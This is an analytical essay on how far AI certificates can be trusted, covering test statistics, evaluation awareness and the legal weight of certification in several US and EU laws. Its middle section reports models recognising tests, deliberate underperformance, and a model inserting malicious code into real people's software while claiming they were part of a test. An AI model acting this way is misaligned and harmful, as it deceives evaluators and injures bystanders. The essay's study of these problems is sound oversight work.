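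A vendor could earn a clean SOC 2 report and still sell an agent that gives dangerous advice, because SOC 2 covers how the vendor protects data. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to fill this gap. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with outside testing every quarter and a certificate that lasts a year. The cybersecurity auditor Schellman explains that agents need separate treatment because, although a developer can retrain a model that makes a mistake, an agent's wrong action may already have set off others in connected systems.

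Schellman also carried out one of the certifications. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification, which it said "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. Another auditing firm, Sensiba, describes AIUC-1 as backed by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a failure, but no set of tests can support a claim as broad as Fieldguide's. An accounting firm considering the product would do better to ask which scenarios the testers used, what counted as a failure, and how many failures there were.

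Quarterly testing is better than a single test, but how much better depends on how often the agent changes. If a vendor updates its agent every two weeks, it releases about six versions between tests. A buyer should find out whether the scheme requires a new test after an important update or lets the updated agent run until the next quarterly test.

The auditor's status and the edition of the criteria also matter. Sensiba, for instance, has announced provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, which means that an observed audit is under way and full accreditation should follow. Ten days after the joint announcement, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the AICPA had opened a public consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria. Two SOC 2 reports with the same title may therefore soon be based on different criteria.

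### How much a run of clean tests can support

Three thousand tests without a failure sounds like a lot, and there is a simple way to work out what such a result is worth. Suppose a certifier runs *n* independent tests, each drawn from the same conditions, and sees no failures. If the system really fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

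(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound and the shortcut the "rule of three". After 300 clean tests the bound is about 1 failure in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in a million, the certifier would need about 3 million clean tests.

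So 3,000 clean tests of ChestReader would be good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 images like those tested. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. At a hospital that reads 500 images a day, a failure about every two days would be consistent with the certificate. Whether this is acceptable depends on what harm a failure does and who is there to catch it.

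The bound also assumes quite a lot, and in practice it is usually too generous:

- The tests may not be independent. If the certifier took 100 X-rays and made 30 slightly altered copies of each, the 3,000 results may carry little more information than 100 would, and the bound is then nearer 3%.
- An average can hide a group. If 2% of the images came from children, only 60 tests bear on children, and the bound for them alone is about 5%.
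- The marking may be imperfect. If the person or program that marks the answers notices only four failures in five, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.
- The vendor may have had several tries. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests cleanly. A vendor that quietly took it to 14 certifiers would have a better than even chance of collecting at least one perfect result.

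One failure in 3,000 tests also weakens the result more than people tend to expect, raising the bound to about 1 in 630. The vendor then has a reason to fix the fault and ask for a retest on the same images. But a pass on images the vendor has already studied gives the hospital very little evidence, so the certifier needs new images for the retest.

This arithmetic doesn't work well for deliberate misuse, because the formula assumes random inputs but an attacker chooses the input most likely to succeed. If one wording in a million gets past a filter, the failure rate will rise above one in a million once somebody posts that wording online and others use it.

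For very rare failures, a certifier needs more than test counts. Engineers who certify aircraft controls have long faced the same problem, and they address it partly by understanding the design well enough to explain why it won't fail. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer that designers trust the AI less and surround it with simpler guards, some of which use ordinary engineering that a certifier can analyse fully.

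In an infusion pump, for example, an AI system might recommend drug doses while a separate circuit blocks any dose above a fixed limit. The certifier can establish that the limit holds without understanding the AI. The claim "this pump will not exceed the limit" may therefore deserve much more confidence than "this system recommends the right dose", though both could be in the same certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that simple guards like this aren't always available. A self-driving car's guard has to detect other cars, and may need AI to do it. ChestReader has the same difficulty, since a guard against missed tumours would have to be able to find tumours.

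### Evaluation awareness

The rule of three covers only conditions like those of the test, and being tested may itself be a condition that affects how a model behaves. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it may be under test. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the certifier can collect 3,000 genuine clean results that give little evidence of how it behaves on a ward.

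In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars had passed tests that were run honestly. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it.

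In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts about how audits, monitoring and investigations of AI systems may become harder. By December the institute had reported, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

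AISI published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on December 2. It includes a finding about a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

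Suppose a certificate rests on 3,000 clean tests of a product, with the same 96% rate. A strict reader might set aside every test in which the model considered that it might be under test. That leaves 120, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40. This is almost certainly too harsh, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it. It also isn't clear that the 120 tests would be typical, or that a model always writes down what it has recognised. But anyone who wants to use all 3,000 needs a reason to think that the recognition didn't change the model's behaviour.

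Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape an actual choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the choices changed, in either direction or size. The criticism seems fair, because a relying party can't correct for an effect without knowing its direction.

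A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, so the direction of the effect is less obvious than the Volkswagen case suggests. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

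Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such a failure as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation or the model thought nobody would get hurt. Their own case supports this, because the people in the original incident were real. A model that can mistake a real programmer for a test character could presumably make the same mistake about a patient.

Someone reading a certificate can count a failure more or less in full, whatever the model took the situation to be, but can count a pass in full only if the model would have behaved the same way without suspecting a test.

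It can be hard to tell whether a model passed a test because its training improved or because it recognized the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this type of test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation to credit. A certificate based on the newer results would look the same either way.

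A certifier can do something about this by measuring the effect instead of only counting how often a model recognises a test. The certifier might run the same cases twice, once with the clues that give the test away and once without them, and compare the failures. For ChestReader the certifier could use a week of the hospital's actual images, in the order they arrived and with the usual clutter around them. If the results barely differ, recognition probably doesn't matter much for this product. A good certificate would report the comparison. (An X-ray reader that only labels images also has less to be strategic about than an agent with access to a network, so the worry should grow with what the system is free to do.)

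The assurance levels are of limited help here because they mainly grade resistance to deception by the company, and even when the company is honest, it and its auditor can both fail to understand the model. AAL-2 auditors use access to a model's internals to look for behaviour that distorts test results, but Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

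### When a certifier fails to find an ability

This problem mostly does not affect positive capability certificates. If ChestReader finds 95% of the tumours in images it has never seen before, it can find tumours. Detecting signs of a test would not have given it that skill.

A certificate that a system lacks an ability rests on failed attempts, but attempts can fail by chance even when the system has the ability. Suppose an insurer wants to know that a coding assistant is unable to break into a company network. The certifier tries ten times to get it to do so, and every attempt fails. If the assistant can do it 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that all ten attempts would fail. An attacker needs only one success, and has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 200 attempts.

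More attempts would reduce the effect of bad luck but wouldn't fix a bad method. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and it takes skill. The certifier may have written poor instructions, or stopped the assistant after an hour when it needed six. The assistant might have succeeded with a standard hacking tool, or with a second copy of the model to check its work. Repeating a weak method 3,000 times gives an excellent bound on how often that method succeeds, but someone else may have a better method, perhaps learned from a paper published after the certificate was issued.

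A careless certifier may also mistake refusal for inability. Many models decline to help with a break-in because their developers trained them to, but anyone who gets around the refusal can use the full ability. A certifier testing for inability therefore needs a version of the model with the filters off, preferably one trained further to stop it refusing. Otherwise the certificate is about a safeguard, and the relying party should ask how strong that safeguard is. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, a form of evaluation awareness that produces low scores. AAL-1 auditors have little chance of catching it, and Brundage and colleagues make looking for it one of the tasks of AAL-2.

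The claim that "the system cannot break into a company network" is nearly always too strong. An insurer can use a narrower claim, such as "three experienced testers, with the filters off and the usual tools, failed in 200 attempts over two weeks", because it can compare that effort with what a criminal could manage. The evidence is stronger if the system also failed at easier steps that any break-in would require, such as finding an unlocked entry point on a practice network. If the system managed nine steps out of ten, the evidence is weaker, since a person could do the tenth.

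Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. If the evidence behind a certificate of inability goes no further than an AAL-1 audit, the insurer would be wise to ask for the same safeguards it would want if the system had the ability.

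## What legal weight the certificate carries

An insurer that doubts a certificate can ask for more safeguards or charge a higher premium, but a patient whose tumour ChestReader missed probably first hears of the certificate when she sues and the vendor's lawyer produces it. Its effect on her claim depends on a sentence or two of legislation, which legislators have recently drafted in very different ways.

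### California's SB 813: from a defence to ordinary evidence

SB 813 was originally much more favourable to developers than the law Governor Newsom signed. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 version as a "certification shield". The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and a certified developer would have had an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she alleges. The only exception was for harm caused by intentional misconduct, so a careless developer would still have been protected.

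The version that the California State Assembly sent back to the Senate in August 2026, which became law, provides no legal shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that somebody performed an audit to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit is therefore ordinary evidence, the weakest of the three weights.

The clause is slightly odd because it refers to the fact of an audit rather than its result. A vendor can tell the jury that it had an audit, but the patient's lawyer will then want to read the report. If the auditor warned that ChestReader did badly on a certain scanner and the vendor did nothing, having the audit may hurt the vendor more than having none. The clause isn't limited to audits by designated IVOs. There is little for it to apply to yet, because the state's Government Operations Agency has until January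 1, 2028 to develop its criteria.

It isn't obvious how much the word "relevant" adds. American courts have long let defendants accused of negligence show that they followed industry practice, but this evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The clause may help vendors a little more in product-defect cases, since the maker's care is not the issue there and California courts have been warier of industry practice as evidence. Since *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), they admit it for some purposes but not others.

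SB 813 is fairly even-handed about all this, since failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

### Ohio's HB 628: a presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give certified companies much more. Under this bill the attorney general would license IVOs, each for named risks and, if the IVO wished, for a named part of the market. AI companies could ignore the scheme. But if an IVO verified a system, there would be a "rebuttable presumption against liability" in any civil suit for personal injury or property damage caused by that system, as long as three conditions held:

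1. The verification was in force when the plaintiff was injured.
2. The injury arose from a risk that the IVO had a licence to verify and did verify for this system.
3. The system belonged to the part of the market that the licence covered, if the licence named one.

These conditions limit the protection. If the IVO verified ChestReader only for missed findings, the presumption would not apply to a claim by a patient who had the wrong operation because ChestReader swapped two people's files.

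Our patient's tumour was a missed finding, so she has to rebut the presumption. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, sets out what that takes. She must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did at least one of the following:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- got the IVO to verify the system by misrepresenting or leaving out something material about it or its risks;
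- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO;
- failed to satisfy a condition on which the IVO had expressly based the verification;
- failed to tell the IVO about newly identified risks, known shortcomings in its safeguards, material changes in the system's risks, or anything else that the IVO required it to disclose;
- failed to carry out a correction that the IVO had prescribed.

She must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. This standard is stricter than the one in an ordinary civil case, where a plaintiff only has to show that her version is more likely than not. The evidence must produce "a firm belief or conviction", as the Ohio Supreme Court put it in *Cross v. Ledford* (1954), but it doesn't have to meet the standard for a criminal conviction.

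The list leaves out ordinary carelessness. It also leaves out the possibility that the certificate was simply wrong. Normally a party rebuts a presumption by disproving the thing presumed. Here the patient could prove beyond any doubt that ChestReader misses one tumour in five, and that the IVO certified it only because somebody mixed up two sets of results, and the presumption would still stand, because neither fact is on the list. (The bill's wording is that the presumption "may be rebutted" in this way, and a court could conceivably find room for other ways. The more natural reading is that the list is complete.)

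When the vendor is honest, HB 628's "rebuttable" presumption is close to conclusive. It resembles Mr Walker's indefeasible title, which has an exception for the holder's own fraud. Ohio's exceptions are much wider than fraud, though, because a vendor that innocently forgot to report a known flaw would also lose its protection.

Suppose that in March one of the vendor's engineers notices that ChestReader does badly on images from a new scanner and writes an email about it, but nobody tells the IVO. In June ChestReader misses the patient's tumour. Her lawyer has to find the email, show that her X-ray came from one of the new scanners, and show that telling the IVO would have made a difference, perhaps because the IVO would have limited its verification to the older machines. If her X-ray came from an older machine, the vendor's silence didn't cause her injury and the presumption holds. If she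 succeeds at every step, she removes the presumption, but she still has to prove the case she would have had to prove without HB 628.

Nearly all the evidence for this is in the vendor's and the IVO's files. HB 628 has no special rule to help a plaintiff obtain it, so her claim would depend largely on whether a judge let her search those files before deciding whether to dismiss it.

The hospital could apparently use the protection too, not just the company that obtained the verification, because the presumption as drafted is against liability for harm caused by a verified system. If the IVO had verified ChestReader on condition that a radiologist review every result, and the hospital let it run alone at night, the patient might be able to cite that breach against the hospital. She might have no argument against the vendor, because it broke no condition.

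The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest justifies giving the IVO a chance to put things right first. A patient's injury from one missed tumour could therefore be reason enough to shut down the IVO and still not be enough to rebut the presumption that its verification created. Revocation wouldn't help the patient, since the test is whether the verification was in force when she was injured.

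Small differences in wording produce very different results, even when the certificate is equally wrong each time:

| Rule | The vendor was honest and the certifier tested the wrong version | The vendor carelessly failed to report the flaw that caused the injury | The vendor lied about that flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as signed | She can win on ordinary proof | She can win on ordinary proof | She can win on ordinary proof |
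| HB 628 | She loses | She can win, with clear and convincing proof | She can win, with clear and convincing proof |
| SB 813, 2025 version | She loses | She loses | She can win if she shows intentional misconduct |
| A fully conclusive certificate | She loses | She loses | She loses |

HB 628 is not law. Representative Ty Mathews introduced it in December 2025. As of September 1, the bill's official page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026), listed three committee hearings in March 2026 and nothing later. Most witnesses, including the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, spoke in favour, and none had registered as an opponent. The bill lapses when the legislative session ends this month unless both chambers pass it.

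### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois requires the audit that California and Ohio leave optional. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, as the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the yearly audits start a year later. They apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

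The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, describes any material departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls. A clean report is therefore mainly about procedures, like a covered audit in California. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue for violations. Presumably they could still sue for ordinary negligence, and either side could use the published report as evidence. The position in California is roughly the same, except that Illinois developers can't avoid creating the evidence.

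The federal bill goes into more detail about what an audit should examine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, would create two separate examinations. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. This has an obvious weakness, which is that a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. So a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over the previous three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and the safeguards were adequate. (The bill also has rules on the IVO's access, on when it must reassess, and on its own immunity from lawsuits.)

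The weight of such a report in court depends on what "adequate" means in the bill. The IVO assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous benefits could therefore pass with considerable risk remaining, so a favourable report doesn't rule out a serious accident. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so the assessment doesn't cover a harm such as one missed tumour.

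The federal bill doesn't give developers a legal defence based on a favourable report. As introduced, though, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. That would threaten Illinois's audits more than the presumption in Ohio's HB 628, which doesn't require developers to do anything.

That part of the bill is already changing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee on September 9, though one of its sponsors had been pushing for a committee vote that month, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported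 ten days later that the full text was still not out. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act uses "presumption" differently from Ohio. European standards bodies write a technical standard, and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company then builds a high-risk AI system to that standard, the authorities presume that the system meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Until the Commission publishes the reference, there is no presumption.

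The company generally gets this presumption by following the standard, not by holding a certificate. Cybersecurity is an exception, because a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can itself raise a presumption on the points it covers. Most high-risk systems that aren't part of another product, such as software that ranks job applicants, never get an outside certificate under the Act, because the company checks them itself. Outside certifiers, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. ChestReader would normally be one of these products. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for such products and four for the biometric systems, and the body can renew it only after reassessing the system.

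Even if a system has such a certificate, national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police products after sale, can demand the company's documents and its training and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to judge conformity and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. If they find that the system breaks the rules despite its certificate, they can order the company to fix it, withdraw it or recall it.

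Under Article 82, an authority may find that a system complies with the whole Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then require the company to deal with the risk. Even a correct certificate of conformity is therefore not conclusive evidence of safety.

Much of this does not apply yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted this year as part of its "digital omnibus" postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products.

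### When a product that complied injures somebody in Europe

The presumption of conformity governs the company's dealings with the authorities. If ChestReader injures a patient in Germany, her claim against the vendor falls instead under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that ChestReader was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless.

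The directive gives non-compliance more weight than compliance. If she shows that ChestReader broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court presumes that it was defective, and the vendor has to prove otherwise. The court doesn't presume that ChestReader was safe if it complied with every rule. Safety requirements are just one of the circumstances the court considers, along with factors such as how people could be expected to use the product and whether it kept learning after the sale.

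Compliance is a full defence only when the law required the feature that made the product defective and caused the harm. This will rarely help an AI vendor, because the AI Act mostly requires companies to manage risks and test their systems, and leaves the design to them. In most cases, the vendor can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A certificate is weak evidence for that, since one certifier's failure to find a flaw doesn't show that no one could have found it.

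The patient gets more help with evidence in Germany than she would in Ohio, where she might have to overcome a presumption in the vendor's favour using documents that the vendor holds. Once she has made a plausible case, the German court can order the vendor to disclose relevant documents, and if the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If ChestReader is so complicated that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the court may also presume one once she shows that it was likely. The vendor can rebut either presumption.

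### Certificates that other law makes conclusive

Conclusive certificates are fairly common outside land registration, and some work well. Traders in grain, oil and other commodities often agree that an inspector's certificate of quality will be "final". In *Toepfer v Continental Grain* (1974), an American inspector had wrongly certified a cargo of durum wheat as the "hard amber" grade the buyer had ordered. The English Court of Appeal held the buyer to the certificate because the parties had agreed that it would be final and had not said that it must be correct.

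Final certificates suit that trade because both sides know the clause and can reflect it in the price, either side might benefit from the next mistake, and the loss is only money. If certificates weren't final, the two sides would be arguing about a cargo that somebody has probably already milled.

Even so, the certificate is final only if the inspector did the job the parties agreed on. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the contract for a cargo of gasoil named a particular method for measuring density. The inspector used a newer, more accurate one, and the Court of Appeal held that the result bound neither party. A hospital that agreed to treat an AI certificate as final could likewise argue that it was not bound if the certifier used a different edition of the standard from the one named in the contract, even a better one.

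The British registrar of companies issues a conclusive certificate for each new company. In *Jubilee Cotton Mills v Lewis* (1924), the registrar had dated the certificate January 6 but hadn't signed it until January 8. The House of Lords held that the company had existed since January 6. This isn't troubling, because a company is created by law and the certificate helps to create it, much as registration made Wall the owner of the Breskvars' land.

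The certificates in *Tinnelly v United Kingdom* (1998) blocked discrimination claims, however good the claimants' proof might have been. Tinnelly, a demolition firm in Northern Ireland, put in the lowest bid for work at a power station but didn't get the contract. It complained of discrimination on grounds of religious belief or political opinion. The Secretary of State then signed a certificate that the refusal was an act done to safeguard national security or protect public safety or public order. By statute, that certificate was conclusive evidence, so the claim could go no further. A group of joiners named McElduff, who had been refused security clearance, faced certificates of the same kind.

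The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this violated the right of access to a court. It accepted that governments have security secrets to protect, but held that blocking the claims altogether was disproportionate, because an independent body could have examined the facts without exposing the secrets. Parliament later set up a special tribunal to hear challenges to such certificates.

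The injured patient is much more like Tinnelly than like the wheat buyer. She never agreed that the certificate would be final, she had no chance to charge for the risk, and the certificate concerns an ordinary fact that a court could investigate. The comparison isn't exact, because HB 628 leaves her some ways to win and an IVO isn't a minister defending the government's own decision. The European court also has no jurisdiction over Ohio. But Ohio's constitution guarantees a remedy in court to anyone injured in their person or goods, so a challenge to HB 628 on similar grounds seems quite likely. It might not succeed, since the state's Supreme Court upheld a law in 2007 that capped some kinds of damages for injured people.

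### Whether certified developers should have legal protection

The case for protection comes largely from Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, and from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs and testified in favour of HB 628. Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies that a government authorises and oversees should certify AI developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Fathom also presents the arrangement as a trade, in which a company that voluntarily meets a demanding standard gets more legal certainty.

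Roughly, the argument for giving certified companies legal protection is that a company that carelessly injures somebody has to pay, but nobody can say in advance what counts as careful with a technology this new. A jury decides years later, already knowing about the accident, and a jury in another state may disagree. Developers therefore fear lawsuits without knowing which safeguards to buy. Legislatures are slow and lack the expertise to write the rules, but expert private certifiers could set standards and revise them as the technology changes. Because a thorough audit is expensive and intrusive, companies need a reason to volunteer for one, and legal protection would give them that reason at no cost to the state.

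If ChestReader's error costs a patient $2 million and a presumption defeats her claim, the loss falls on her, her family or her health insurer. The vendor could have spread it over all its customers through its prices. Mr Frazer could at least claim compensation. HB 628 provides no such claim, and the attorney general could use the fees paid by IVOs only to run the scheme. Ohio would therefore be adopting the curtain principle of land registration without the insurance principle.

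Protection also weakens a developer's incentive to make its product safer. Suppose the vendor could add a second check to ChestReader for $100,000, and the check would prevent $1 million of injuries on average. A vendor that expected to pay for the injuries would add the check, but one that expected the presumption to defeat the claims would save $100,000 by leaving it out, unless the IVO insisted. HB 628 would help by requiring the vendor to tell the IVO about any shortcoming it knew of, but the vendor would still be protected if the IVO accepted the shortcoming. Whether the check was added would then depend on the IVO's judgement, whereas under ordinary liability the vendor would also have its own money at stake.

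Supporters can reply that injured people don't do very well now. Proving that a complicated AI system was defective takes expensive experts, many victims never sue, and nobody can sue over a harm whose cause they never discover. A scheme that prevents injuries helps even the people who would never have got to court.

This is a serious reply, and simple arithmetic shows when it would be right. If AI systems cause losses of *L* a year and victims recover a share *c* of them through the courts, the victims bear (1 − *c*)*L*. If certification prevents a share *r* of the losses but legal protection blocks all claims for the rest, they bear (1 − *r*)*L*. As a group, they are better off only if *r* is greater than *c*. If the courts now return 10% of victims' losses, certification has to prevent more than 10% of the harm, which sounds achievable, but if the courts return half, it has to prevent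 more than half.

HB 628 wouldn't block every claim, so the real threshold would be somewhat lower. On the other hand, *r* should include only the harm that certification prevents because of the legal protection. If big customers and insurers would insist on certificates anyway, the protection prevents little additional harm. Nobody has good figures for either *r* or *c*, since the schemes have barely started. Even if victims gain as a group, the patient with a strong case against an honest vendor still loses a claim that she would have won.

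Under HB 628, dishonest companies lose their protection, and the rebuttal list is a reasonable attempt to catch them. But the list doesn't address honest mistakes, and an AI certificate can easily be wrong without anybody lying, for instance because the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

Ball's own proposal is easier to defend than HB 628 because it is narrower. It would protect developers when a customer misuses a model, such as when a criminal uses it to break into a company's network. The victim may still bear the loss, since they will probably never find the criminal, but the developer isn't the main wrongdoer. The rule wouldn't apply to ChestReader's patient, because nobody misused ChestReader.

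Legislators who want to reward certification have milder options too. A certificate could create a presumption that the vendor took reasonable care, which the patient could rebut by proving otherwise under the ordinary standard of proof. The vendor would have an advantage in a close case but would still lose if the evidence was clearly against it. For now, some of the pressure in Congress is in the opposite direction. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has put forward a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

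Supporters of strong protection do have one good American precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a regulator's approval worked almost like a conclusive certificate, even against a patient who had never seen it. A balloon catheter had burst in his artery during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer under state law over the device's safety, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and federal law barred the states from adding their own requirements.

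But the protection in *Riegel* came with an unusually thorough examination by a public agency. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for that kind of approval. Most new devices reach the market through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), an earlier case, the Court let patients sue over a device that had gone through the quicker review. Saskatchewan similarly tied protection to examination when its registry stopped reading mortgages. Under HB 628, by contrast, once the attorney general had approved an IVO's plan, a 20-hour verification would raise the same presumption as a 1,200-hour one.

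## Deciding whether inspection is worth its cost

A hospital can usually ask to see the evidence behind a certificate before signing a contract, whatever weight a court would give the certificate. Opening a certificate means inspecting that evidence, or repeating the tests, instead of relying on the certifier's conclusion. A hospital that opened every certificate would pay for much of the certifiers' work a second time, but if it never opened any, it would be trusting careless certifiers as much as careful ones.

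### The inspection rule

A relying party should open a certificate if

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *R*) > *C*

where

- *p* is the chance that the certificate is wrong and a loss follows;
- *q* is the chance that an inspection would find the fault in time to prevent the loss;
- *L* is the size of the loss;
- *R* is the indemnity the relying party could recover, an indemnity being a promise, backed by money, to compensate those who suffer loss because a certificate was wrong;
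- *C* is the cost of the inspection.

A buyer that relies on the certificate expects to lose *p* × (*L* − *R*) on average. A buyer that inspects pays *C* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *R*), because inspections miss some faults. The difference between the two losses is *p* × *q* × (*L* − *R*), so inspection pays when that is more than *C*. (*R* should be what the buyer really expects to receive, since a compensation fund can run out of money.)

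The buyer can make a fair guess at most of these, but rarely at *p*. So it helps to solve for the value of *p* at which inspecting and relying cost the same:

p* = *C* / (*q* × (*L* − *R*))

The buyer then only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below p*, which is much easier than estimating that chance. That judgement may still be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should treat warnings about AI, points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities. They have to when doing nothing is one of the options, as it is for a buyer who could file the certificate unread.

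### Four cases

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for real products. In all four, an inspection has a 50% chance of finding the fault in time (*q* = 0.5).

| Case | Cost of inspection | Uncovered loss (*L* − *R*) | Break-even p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm's customer-service chatbot | $20,000 | $100,000 | 40% |
| A hospital's triage assistant, which sorts patients by urgency | $60,000 | $4 million | 3% |
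| Forty small firms sharing one inspection of the same chatbot | $20,000 in total | $4 million in total | 1% |
| A model that could cause $1 billion of uncovered harm | $10 million | $1 billion | 2% |

The small firm should rely on its certificate, because only a very bad certifier would have 40% of its certificates turn out to be wrong and lead to a loss.

The hospital's decision is closer. It could judge the certifier by its record, using the same arithmetic as the rule of three for clean tests. Six earlier certificates that led to no loss would make the small firm 95% confident that *p* is below 40%. For the same confidence, the hospital would need about 100 to get below 3%, and the forty firms about 300 to get below 1%. The billion-dollar model would require about 150, and a certifier is unlikely to have examined that many models of that kind. These counts also assume that the next certificate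 resembles the earlier ones and that any losses have had time to be discovered. A hospital that lacks such a record, and whose certificate leaves several obvious questions unanswered, should probably inspect the evidence behind it.

The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose an inspection wrongly fails a sound triage assistant 5% of the time, and the hospital loses $200,000 by giving the product up. That adds about $10,000 to the expected cost of inspecting and raises p* from 3% to 3.5%.

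### How often an inspection finds the fault

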